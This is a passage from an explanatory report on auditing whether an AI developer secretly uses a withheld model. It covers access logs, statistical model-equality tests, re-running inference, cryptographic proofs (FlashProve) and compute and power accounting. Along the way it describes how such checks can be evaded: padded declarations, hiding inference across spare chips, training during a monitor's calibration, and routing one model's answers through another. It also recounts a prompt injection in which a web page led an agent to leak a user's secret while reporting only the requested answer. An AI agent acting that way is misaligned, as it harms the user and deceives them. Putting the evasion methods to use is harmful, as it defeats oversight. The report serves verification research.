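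Certificate Transparency has also had failures. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certification authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. Fina said they were for internal testing. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs a service that monitors these logs for its customers, but it did not notice them until outsiders reported them in September 2025. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that its system did not send alerts for this type of certificate and that there were too many entries for staff to check by hand. It also called the discovery lucky, because most of the programs that would have relied on these certificates do not require logging.

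The operator of a log can also show different versions to different readers. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not prevent this, so readers must trust the operator or compare what they have seen. A developer running its own access log could show the auditor a version that leaves out some uses, unless everyone had to check the log against the same published root hash.

### Looking for requests that nobody logged

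An omission from the developer's logs is easier to find when somebody else has recorded the same event. Customers can count the requests they sent, and cloud companies can count the requests they carried. An auditor can ask both for their counts, much as financial auditors write to a company's bank to confirm its balance. This would reveal that a known customer used the model more than the developer reported, but the auditor cannot ask customers she doesn't know about.

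Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, tried this kind of matching on CORDE, a system that runs an AI model in a protected environment and makes the model's software record any user data before sending it outside. They had an AI agent attempt 723 tasks that used outside services, and separately recorded what those services received. All 13,402 requests matched log entries one to one.

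CORDE reduces omissions by sending data only after the log confirms that it has recorded an entry. Each user's entries are numbered consecutively, and the log signs a statement of the latest number, so someone who is told there are 50 entries can check for all 50. This added 0.44% to the average time per task, or less than a second on tasks that took about two and a half minutes.

CORDE records data leaving the system, and a provider could apply the same rule to a restricted model by releasing each answer only after logging who asked for it. This is promising for servers that run the approved software, but it relies on secure hardware and on somebody having reviewed the code. It would not cover a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

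Auditors can also plant test requests. For example, an auditor could arrange for approved customers to send 3,000 requests at times known only to her, then check that all of them appear in the log. If the system were losing one record in 1,000 at random, she would have a 95% chance of noticing. Guo and colleagues propose a similar way to check which model a provider runs, in which an auditor sends requests as an ordinary user and then demands proof of how the provider handled them. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cannot recognise the auditor's requests and cheats on at least 10% of all requests.

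Those assumptions are reasonable for a provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, since it has to do this often to save much. They fit a secret user badly, because one person's requests could be a tiny share of the total and might go through a separate access route that no test request uses. The auditor should therefore also try to gain access she shouldn't have, for example with a cancelled key or from the account of an employee whose team isn't allowed to use the model. The group that reached Mythos in April guessed where the model was located, and an auditor could have tried the same.

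### Who is behind the key?

An API key identifies an account, not a person. A bank might build one key into a tool that thousands of its employees use, and only the bank's own sign-in records could show which employee made a request. The April intruders used a contractor's access, so their requests may have carried valid credentials and passed every comparison in the table above. Someone who resells access would similarly appear in the logs as one busy customer.

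Unusual behaviour sometimes reveals these users, for instance when an account normally used during office hours in Ohio becomes active at night from another country. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

When customers use a Mythos-class model through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, the stored prompts and answers stay in that company's cloud. An auditor with full access to Anthropic's own systems could therefore still need permission from both Amazon and Google. The logs can also have gaps under ordinary settings. Ansari notes that Google always logs administrative changes, but someone has to turn on its data access logs separately.

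The developer's own staff are probably the hardest users to track. They may reach a model through research tools that bypass the customer gateway, or load the weights directly onto a research cluster, and they aren't billed for their use. The auditor would need records of who opened the weight files and what ran on each cluster. Even a cooperative developer might struggle to find all of these records. Anthropic overlooked a set of its own test transcripts while investigating break-ins by its models.

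### Keeping customers' requests private

An auditor who only wants to know who used a model doesn't need the prompts and answers. Account names, times, model versions and token counts are enough for most of the comparisons above. These records can still be sensitive, since a sudden rise in a bank's use of Mythos might suggest that it had found a serious security hole, but they reveal far less than the code the bank submitted.

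Checking what a model was used for usually requires the content of the exchanges, and providers are giving up some of their own access to it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, lets customers keep monitoring records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for serious misuse and warn the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's employees. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests and shows OpenAI's staff the type and severity of a problem but not the text.

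These systems protect customers' privacy from the provider, but they make an auditor's job harder. If a customer is secretly misusing a restricted model, the best evidence may be in storage that the customer controls. An auditor would want the right to run her own checks on that evidence and a guarantee that the customer cannot delete it.

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated one way to investigate private records without handing them over. In their test, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent followed it but mentioned only the opening hours in its reply. The user found the secret in CORDE's log. A second AI agent then read the conversation inside the protected environment and reported the cause to the provider, leaving out the secret. The system also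 logged that report, so the user could see exactly what the provider had learned.

An auditor could ask questions about customers' use of a restricted model in the same way. But she would have to trust the AI agent that answers them, and in CORDE's design the provider supplies the agent's model.

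## How can anyone tell which model produced an answer?

A developer could claim to withhold model X but still use it to answer the public under the name of model Y. The access log would correctly show that an approved customer requested Y, but not that X answered. To detect the switch, a verifier needs evidence about the answer itself or the computation that produced it.

Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't help, because its developer can train or instruct it to give any name. The quality of an answer isn't a safe guide either. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that judging from a model's output alone is unreliable, even when the responses are good.

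Most research on the problem concerns customers who pay for an expensive model and get a cheap one, as the buyers of resold Gemini access did. *NanoZK* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs, notes that only contracts deter such swaps today. A developer hiding X would instead serve a better model than the one advertised, so customers would have little reason to complain. The same tests can check for both kinds of swap. The tests differ mainly in how much the provider has to hand over.

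### Comparing samples from outside

A language model's answers to the same question usually vary, because at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the service picks one at random according to those probabilities. Some wordings turn up more often than others, and this pattern differs from model to model. A verifier can therefore collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the declared model, then test whether one model could have written both sets.

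Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test of this kind that needs nothing from the provider except ordinary access. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses 25 prompts. In the main experiments these were 100-character fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. She collects an average of ten continuations per prompt from the service, each up to 50 tokens long, and the same number from the reference copy.
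3. She takes pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. She averages this count for pairs within the reference set, for pairs within the service's set, and for pairs with one member from each.
4. She adds the two within-set averages and subtracts twice the between-set average.

If the same model wrote both sets, the result should be close to zero, because continuations from different sets are as alike as continuations from the same set. Chance can still move the result away from zero. Gao and colleagues measured how far by repeatedly drawing both sets from the reference model, then chose a threshold that only 5% of these comparisons would exceed.

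With 250 answers on each side, the test detected small alterations in a median of 77.4% of trials. These alterations were watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the choice of words, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap in every trial except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. It distinguished the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 75% of the time.

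Gao and colleagues then tried the test on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter 1% threshold and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every service from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The researchers disclosed his connection to the company and did not share results with any provider before publication.

Llama suited this experiment because Meta publishes the weights, so anybody can produce a reference sample. Nobody outside the developer can do that for a withheld model. The developer would have to let the verifier query X, and the verifier would need some reason to believe that the model answering was X. A restricted model is a little easier to check, because an approved customer could supply the sample.

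The test also weakens quickly if X answers only some of the questions. Suppose a chatbot sends a share *s* of its traffic to X and the rest to Y. The test estimates a squared distance, so the gap between this mixture and pure Y is only *s*² times the gap between X and Y. If X handles one question in ten, the gap falls to a hundredth, and the verifier needs roughly 100 times as many answers, such as 25,000 instead of 250. She can reduce that number by guessing which questions go to X. If she suspects that X handles the hardest programming problems, she can ask hard programming problems instead of using prompts from Wikipedia.

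### Why honest services look different

A failed test shows that two sets of answers differ, but not why. Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. But the samples suggested that Perplexity's version gave less varied answers than the original, which a change of settings could explain.

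Providers have many legitimate reasons to change a model's output. They add hidden instructions to customers' prompts, update their software and adjust the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the service picks less likely tokens. The choice of host can also affect the output. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that an auditor could tell apart two companies' versions of the same open model from the text alone, perfectly for one model and fairly poorly for another. The companies used different numerical precision as well as different systems, so the experiment could not show which caused the difference.

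Newer tests are designed to ignore such variation. The method in that paper flagged a small, honest change of temperature 8% of the time, barely more often than when nothing had changed. It estimated the amount of substitution at 0.04 for the temperature change and 0.53 for a different underlying model. *API-TAIL* (2026) first finds the temperature at which the reference model best matches the service, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. The auditor compares this count with those from a collection of legitimate set-ups, which should reduce false alarms if the collection resembles what honest providers do.

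AI agents require a different comparison because much of their output consists of actions. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a suspect service and a trusted reference the same situations and compares how often each one chooses each software tool. With enough samples, the method can detect any difference in these frequencies.

Derivative models are a harder problem. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. This worked even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia. This sensitivity helps customers check whether a service has changed, but it could mislead someone looking for a withheld model, because a lightly fine-tuned copy of X would no longer match X even though it kept most of X's abilities.

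The size of the difference offers a clue, since models from one family usually produced similar text. But the clue is unreliable, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4 produced very different text even though OpenAI made both. A statistical test is therefore an inexpensive way to find services that deserve a closer look, but a poor basis for accusing or clearing a developer.

### Running the request again

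A verifier who can use the weights has much better options, starting with a stronger statistical test. *DiFR* (2025) describes one in which she takes a single answer from the service and about 100 from her own copy of the model, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's choice of token. If the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly from top to bottom.

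The verifier can learn more by repeating particular requests. The provider keeps a record of each prompt, the settings and the answer. The verifier picks some of these records, runs the declared model on the same prompts on a machine she trusts, and checks whether it would have given the recorded answers. She can do this by feeding the recorded text through the model in one pass and checking which token it would have chosen at each point, which is much faster than generating each answer again.

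However, two honest runs often produce different outputs, partly because tokens are chosen with deliberate randomness. Computers generate this randomness from a starting number called a *seed*, so the provider can record the seed and the verifier can reuse it.

Rounding is harder to deal with, because chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many other customers' requests the chip is handling.

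These errors are tiny, but occasionally two tokens have almost the same score and rounding determines which one is chosen. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers may differ from that point on. A verifier who insisted on identical text would accuse honest providers. Software can force the same order of addition every time, but it slows the model somewhat, and the provider would have to run it on all its servers.

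The alternative is to set a tolerance for disagreement. *DiFR* compares each recorded token with the choice of a trusted reference model that uses the same seed. If the reference gives its own choice a score of 7.31 and the recorded token 7.30, rounding could easily explain the difference. But if the recorded tokens repeatedly score several points lower than the reference's choices, another model probably wrote them. To set the tolerance, the verifier can run the right model on several kinds of hardware beforehand and measure how far the results differ.

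*DiFR* reports that this method could recognise a model quantized to 4 bits per weight within 300 tokens of output, or a couple of paragraphs, with an AUC above 0.999. This means that a random output from the quantized model would look more suspicious than a random honest one more than 99.9% of the time. A quantized model is nearly the same as the original, so a swap between X and Y should normally be easier to catch.

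*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives another measure of how tight the tolerance can be. It considers an attacker who smuggles out stolen data by making a server choose slightly unusual tokens. For an open model with 30 billion parameters and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the check limited the attacker to less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity for carrying hidden information. The check runs on a separate, isolated server, so it does not slow down the service. It also flags ordinary bugs, so someone has to investigate each alarm before calling it cheating.

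Given these results, re-running looks like the most practical of the strong methods, at least when the developer cooperates. The experiments on smuggling used open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, so a developer would have to recalibrate the tolerance for a leading model. The verifier must also run secret weights and read customers' requests, which probably means working on the developer's premises. She needs records to check, but developers delete most prompts and answers after about 30 days, so she would have to visit often or have them set a sample aside.

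### FlashProve

A cryptographic proof could give the verifier the same assurance without access to the weights. This is called *provable inference*, and until recently it was far too slow for large models. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype that it built with researchers at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare.

FlashProve uses a *zkSNARK*, a short proof that somebody carried out a computation correctly, which anyone can check without learning the secret numbers that went into it. 孙 (Sun, 2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, gives a detailed account of the technical report. The process has three stages:

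1. **Commitment.** The provider processes the weights and publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fits only that exact set of numbers. If the provider later changes the weights, proofs from the new ones will not match the old fingerprint.
2. **Proof.** The provider answers a request in the usual way. Afterwards, separate hardware repeats the computation, records each multiplication, rounding and other operation, and produces a proof that these steps used the committed weights and led to the answer.
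3. **Check.** The client runs a program that takes the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof, and accepts or rejects the proof.

A simpler case shows how an ordinary computer can check work that needed an expensive AI chip. Suppose a provider multiplies two square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 4,096 rows, and reports the result as *C*. Recomputing *C* in the obvious way takes about 69 billion multiplications. But the client can pick a random list of 4,096 numbers, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes only about 50 million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ, as long as the provider could not predict *r*.

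zkSNARKs extend this kind of random spot check to a whole computation. In FlashProve, hash functions turn what would otherwise be a live exchange of questions and answers into a single file. The random choices depend on data that the provider has already fixed, so it cannot arrange its errors to avoid them. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Anthropic expects the method to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

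Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. It is a *mixture of experts*, which means that it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 17 billion. FlashProve does work in proportion to those 17 billion, while also proving that the model selected the right experts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these results:

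| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Size of each proof | About 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time, compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

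The 110 tokens include the prompt, and in the main test each proof checked only one token of the answer. Sun reports that checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time, and that the system then covered about 39 reply tokens per second. Both figures depend on proving 24 requests together, which took about 223 seconds. Proving a single request took 58 seconds. The comparison with ordinary inference counts only the time a standard system needs to read the input, not the time to write a reply.

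This is still a large improvement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. According to Sun, that proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took another 17.7 hours to check, though it ran on a much smaller machine and the two tests were set up differently.

### What proving would cost an auditor

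Proving every answer would multiply a provider's hardware needs many times over, but an auditor needs only a sample. A sample of 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching a violation that occurs in one request in 1,000. At FlashProve's tested speed, one H100 could prove 3,000 short requests to Maverick in just under eight hours. The proof files would total about 56 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about 14 hours. If a provider instead proved one request in every 1,000 year-round, each at 95 times the usual cost, its GPU bill would rise by about 10%.

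The auditor should choose the requests after the provider has answered them. Otherwise the provider could use Y for those and X for others.

Proofs that require less computation may be good enough for this purpose. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking only a sample of the computation behind each answer. A single check might miss a swapped model, but a provider that cheats repeatedly faces many checks. Secure hardware that signs a statement of which model it ran could require even less computation, if the verifier trusts the hardware.

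### Why FlashProve is not ready for commercial models

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, including both prompt and answer. A bank that asks Mythos to look for flaws in a large program would send far more. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) explains that FlashProve also covers only *greedy decoding*, in which the model always chooses the token with the highest score. Commercial services usually choose tokens at random. An extension could presumably include the random seed in the proof, but the released version does not.

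Rounding causes problems here too. FlashProve uses a whole-number version of the model because exact arithmetic is easier to prove. Commercial services generally run versions that use approximate arithmetic, and the two versions occasionally produce different tokens. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or persuade clients to accept some mismatches.

Secrecy is another obstacle. The proof hides the weights, the intermediate results and the choice of experts, but Sun notes that it does not hide the model's architecture, or how its layers fit together. Meta has published Maverick's architecture, but Anthropic and OpenAI treat much of theirs as a trade secret.

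The software may also contain mistakes. Claude helped write it, and the team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the main security guarantees. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the version checked in Lean and the running code all match. The release includes a slow checking program with guarantees checked in Lean and a fast one without them. The two agreed on every test proof, so an auditor could use the fast program and repeat some checks with the slow one.

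Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". For now, an auditor checking a leading commercial model will have to rely on re-running.

### What a proof would show about model X

If these problems were solved, an auditor could be more certain which model was answering than any test from outside would allow. Suppose a developer publishes a commitment to model Y, the auditor picks 3,000 of its chatbot's recent answers, and all 3,000 proofs are valid. She can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the chatbot's answers came from anything other than Y. If the developer had been sending its hardest 1% of questions to X, she would almost certainly have noticed.

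She would still have to find out whether Y was derived from X, because a commitment identifies a set of weights but not their origin. If Y were a fine-tuned copy of X, every proof would be valid even though the public would be using a derivative of the withheld model. She should also ask for proofs of some answers from Y's safety tests, to confirm that evaluators tested the same weights that customers now use.

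The developer could also get round a proof by using both models. It could have X write an answer, then place that answer in Y's hidden instructions with an order to repeat it. Y would then really have produced the text. To catch this, the auditor has to see Y's whole input, including any part hidden from the customer.

Two of Anthropic's current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share their weights, so proving which weights produced an answer would not show which model did. An answer from either could carry a proof against the same commitment. A useful proof would also have to show that Fable's classifiers ran and that the provider obeyed their results.

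Proofs about public answers also don't cover uses of X that produce no public answer. Employees could run X on 16 chips in another building while all the chatbot's proofs were valid. Sun raises a similar problem with a proposal to let companies use certain chips for inference but not for training stronger models. Proofs could show that the inference took place, but not that the company did no training at the same time. To learn whether X was idle, a verifier would have to add up all the proven work and compare it with what the developer's hardware could have done.

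## Can compute accounting rule out hidden use?

*Compute accounting* compares the work a developer has declared and shown with the work its chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the developer cannot have done much secret work on the chips the verifier knows about, even if it falsified every log.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the verifier's job into four checks:

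1. The developer really did the work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The developer's known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The developer has no hidden data centres.

Compute accounting, the third check, depends on the first because if the developer claims work it didn't do, the compute left unaccounted for will look too small. A developer that cheats will target the weakest of the four checks, or split a secret job between spare computing time at a known site and a small hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for such splitting by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

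### From chips to a remainder

The unit of account is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A leading AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second (a million billion) at its peak. In practice it does fewer, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Utilisation* is the share of the peak that the chip actually achieves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) puts these together in one formula:

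compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

A verifier could use it as follows:

1. **Count the chips.** Inspectors compare purchase records with the machines in the racks. Electricity meters on the servers show how long each one was active.
2. **Work out the capacity.** She multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran.
3. **Verify the declared work.** She re-runs a random sample of it, or asks for proofs, and then calculates how many chip-hours all of it should have taken.
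4. **Subtract.**

Take the developer of model X again, with its 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month it declares a training job of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about 65.8 trillion tokens of inference. A model does roughly two FLOP per token for each weight it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If the chips achieve 40% utilisation in training and 10% in inference, the month looks like this:

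| | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chips for 30 days | 72.0 |
| Declared training | 34.7 |
| Declared inference | 36.6 |
| Unexplained | 0.7 |

The unexplained time is 1% of the total, the equivalent of 1,000 chips running all month.

### Why the remainder is uncertain

That 1% is only as accurate as the utilisation figures used to calculate it. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. If the developer's inference ran at 11% instead of 10%, it needed only 33.2 million chip-hours. Another 3.3 million would then be free for secret work, equal to about 4,600 chips. Changes in temperature also matter at this level of precision. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, they caused throughput to vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

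A suspicious verifier should therefore assume that the developer is very efficient, so that declared work explains as few chip-hours as possible. But an honest developer with inefficient software will then fail the test, because its work really did use more chip-hours than the verifier assumed. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed efficiency on what similar jobs have achieved in practice. The verifier could also help an honest developer reach that efficiency, which would lower the developer's electricity bill.

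Hardware also often performs more operations than a model requires. In training, the computer runs text forward through the model to get a prediction, then works backward to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again.

Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass instead of storing its results raises the total to about eight. A developer that stored the results could falsely claim to have recomputed them. If the verifier believed the claim, a quarter of the operations she attributed to training could have been used for something else. Inference doesn't normally involve this recomputation.

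Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips. The simplest, shown in the table, counts active chip-hours and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. The second estimates the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, and limits how much recomputation the developer may claim. This avoids guessing at utilisation but requires a good model of the energy used per operation, which varies with the type of arithmetic and the chip's speed and temperature. The third checks that each chip's pattern of power use matches the job it was supposed to be doing.

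All three can fail if the developer pads its declarations. It could declare the same job several times, show the verifier code with pointless operations that it never ran, or declare answers that took little compute to predict. The verifier can look for near-duplicates and ask for the model's intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues expect pointless code to be harder to detect. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out a similar weakness in cryptographic proofs of inference, which a specially built "hollow" model can pass with little compute. The paper instead derives an upper limit on how much secret work could be consistent with a given record of power use.

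### What fits into 1%

Suppose that the verifier overcomes all this, and the remainder really is no more than 1,000 chips.

At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the developer about a month with all its chips but about eight years with these 1,000, by which time the model would be out of date.

Accounting that is good enough to exclude a large secret training run can still leave room for a great deal of secret inference. At 10% utilisation, the same chips do 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, which is enough to generate 500,000 tokens a second from a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. With that, the developer could run 10,000 AI agents around the clock, each writing 50 tokens a second, which is faster than any human typist.

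These figures depend on several assumptions and leave out the computing needed to process the text that agents read. If X used ten times as many weights per token, the 1,000 chips could run only 1,000 agents. The table varies only the share of computing that the verifier cannot explain.

| Unexplained share | Equivalent chips | Time to train with 10²⁶ FLOP | Agents at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
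| 10% | 10,000 | 9.5 months | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8 years | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 79 years | 1,000 |
| 0.016% | 16 | 495 years | 160 |

The last row shows the smallest amount of computing that could run a working copy of X, if a copy needs 16 chips. To rule out even one copy running full-time, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.98% of the developer's computing. The research on utilisation offers no evidence that anyone can do this. Baker and colleagues aim only to verify rules on work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, and they warn that a small deployment could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error.

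Secret inference is also easier to spread across machines than secret training. The chips in a large training run have to work in step, so one slow chip delays the rest. Conversations with a model don't depend on each other, so a developer could run them on many different machines during quiet periods. A verifier looking for 1,000 suspicious chips might find none, because the hidden work would make every server in the building only slightly busier than it should be.

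The reassuring result for training applies only to very large runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international limits on training, with bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The 1,000 spare chips would reach the lowest of these limits in a month. Fine-tuning usually takes much less compute, so the developer could also use the spare chips to make a derivative of X.

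### Watching the chips from outside

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated how soon governments could use each part of a compute accounting scheme. They judged that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the other methods needed years of research. They called re-running declared work on computers that both sides trust "a tall order", and thought it would be difficult to identify a chip's work from its power use if a state was trying to hide that work. They also thought it would be far from trivial to show that too few chip-hours remained for a violation.

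Experiments in 2026 have made power monitoring look more promising, at least for catching training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a clamp-on probe to measure the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 chip during 23.4 hours of training, inference and idle time. Earlier classifiers were fitted to examples of both permitted and forbidden work, so they could miss forbidden work disguised in new ways. One by Rahman and Tajdari was 98% accurate on ordinary training but caught only 43% of training disguised in a way that was not among its examples. Kimpson instead fitted a model to permitted work alone and used it to flag anything that looked different.

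The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a day when 188 short bursts of training were hidden among periods of inference. It detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is excellent for one chip, but across 100,000 chips it would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier looking for a big training run could ignore isolated alarms and wait for thousands of chips to trigger alarms together, but that wouldn't help her find a job running on 16 chips.

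She would also need clean recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson found that a developer could make the monitor miss disguised training by running some training while she made them. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold hid one kind of disguised training completely. The monitor still flagged ordinary training, so it would have appeared to work in a routine test.

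Kimpson treated inference as permitted, which is the bigger limitation for someone looking for a withheld model. The experiment used a tiny model with 168 million weights and did not test whether the monitor could tell one model's inference from another's. If the developer ran X on a chip declared to be running Y, the current might look different, but nobody has shown that it would.

Metering a whole building's power is cheaper than putting a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that relies on the rhythm of large training runs, in which the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

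Of the eight ways tested to hide the rhythm, only one worked well. An operator that made the amount of work in each step vary wildly could escape detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

No one has yet repeated this with measurements from a real data centre. In the simulations, the main training run used 90% of the power that varied with AI work, so the results don't show that a meter could detect a job using 1%. The method also cannot detect secret inference, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times and produce no steady rhythm, and the tests treated inference as the innocent alternative to training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates power monitoring as ready for coarse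 detection, but notes that by itself it cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling.

Restricting the connections between chips also limits training more than use. Scher and Thiergart propose letting chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with anything outside their group. This should make it inefficient to train a large model across many groups while leaving enough bandwidth for text. It is one of their more promising ideas for stopping training, but by design it would leave the developer free to run X.

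A limit on the volume of traffic would not stop the 10,000 agents in the example. At about four bytes per token, they would write two megabytes a second in total, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry. A verifier would therefore have to know what the traffic was. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and later asking the developer to show that its declared work accounts for all of it. This could expose secret answers sent outside. It would be less useful against agents that spend months improving the developer's own software and rarely send anything out.

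### Data centres that nobody declared

The discussion so far assumes that the verifier knows where all the chips are. If the developer has another 1,000 in a building it never mentioned, the accounts for the 100,000 known chips can still balance perfectly.

Satellites can find very large data centres but often miss small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the dividing line at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery that would look unusual on an ordinary building with the same floor area. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

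A site with 1,000 chips uses about one megawatt, and its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket. One hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The 16 chips needed for a single copy of X would typically fill two servers. These estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if it is deliberately concealed.

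Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for the buildings that house them. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory they need, so counting can start with those companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require sales records from chip designers, server manufacturers and distributors, and would use satellite images and electricity data to look for gaps.

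Existing records would give a verifier a good start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. However, it has traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings.

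A private developer is easier to check than a government, because it has to buy its chips and usually leaves invoices, delivery records and electricity bills. An auditor could probably use these records to find 1,000 undeclared chips if the company had bought them under its own name, but would be much less likely to notice two servers.

Good security could make hidden sites less important. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely monitored data centre. If that worked, the verifier would only have to account for chips with access to the weights. For a model like X, this looks more practical than finding every spare chip in the world. But because copying leaves no trace, the security has to work from the day the developer trains the model.

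### Rented and foreign chips

A developer can rent the chips it uses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total computing twice a year, either to the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau or to accredited auditors, and support the totals with billing records. Cloud companies would also have to share data, since a customer could otherwise stay below a limit by splitting its rentals among them.

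Such reports would help a verifier learn how much compute the developer had rented in its own name. But a subsidiary could still rent on its behalf, and a foreign provider might not report at all. To address the problem of foreign chips, Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep most AI hardware in countries that cooperate, and holding a cloud provider or government responsible for violations it should have noticed and reported.

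This might work for rentals of thousands of chips, but it seems unlikely to work for rentals of 16, an ordinary order for a university or a small company.

### Trade secrets and better software

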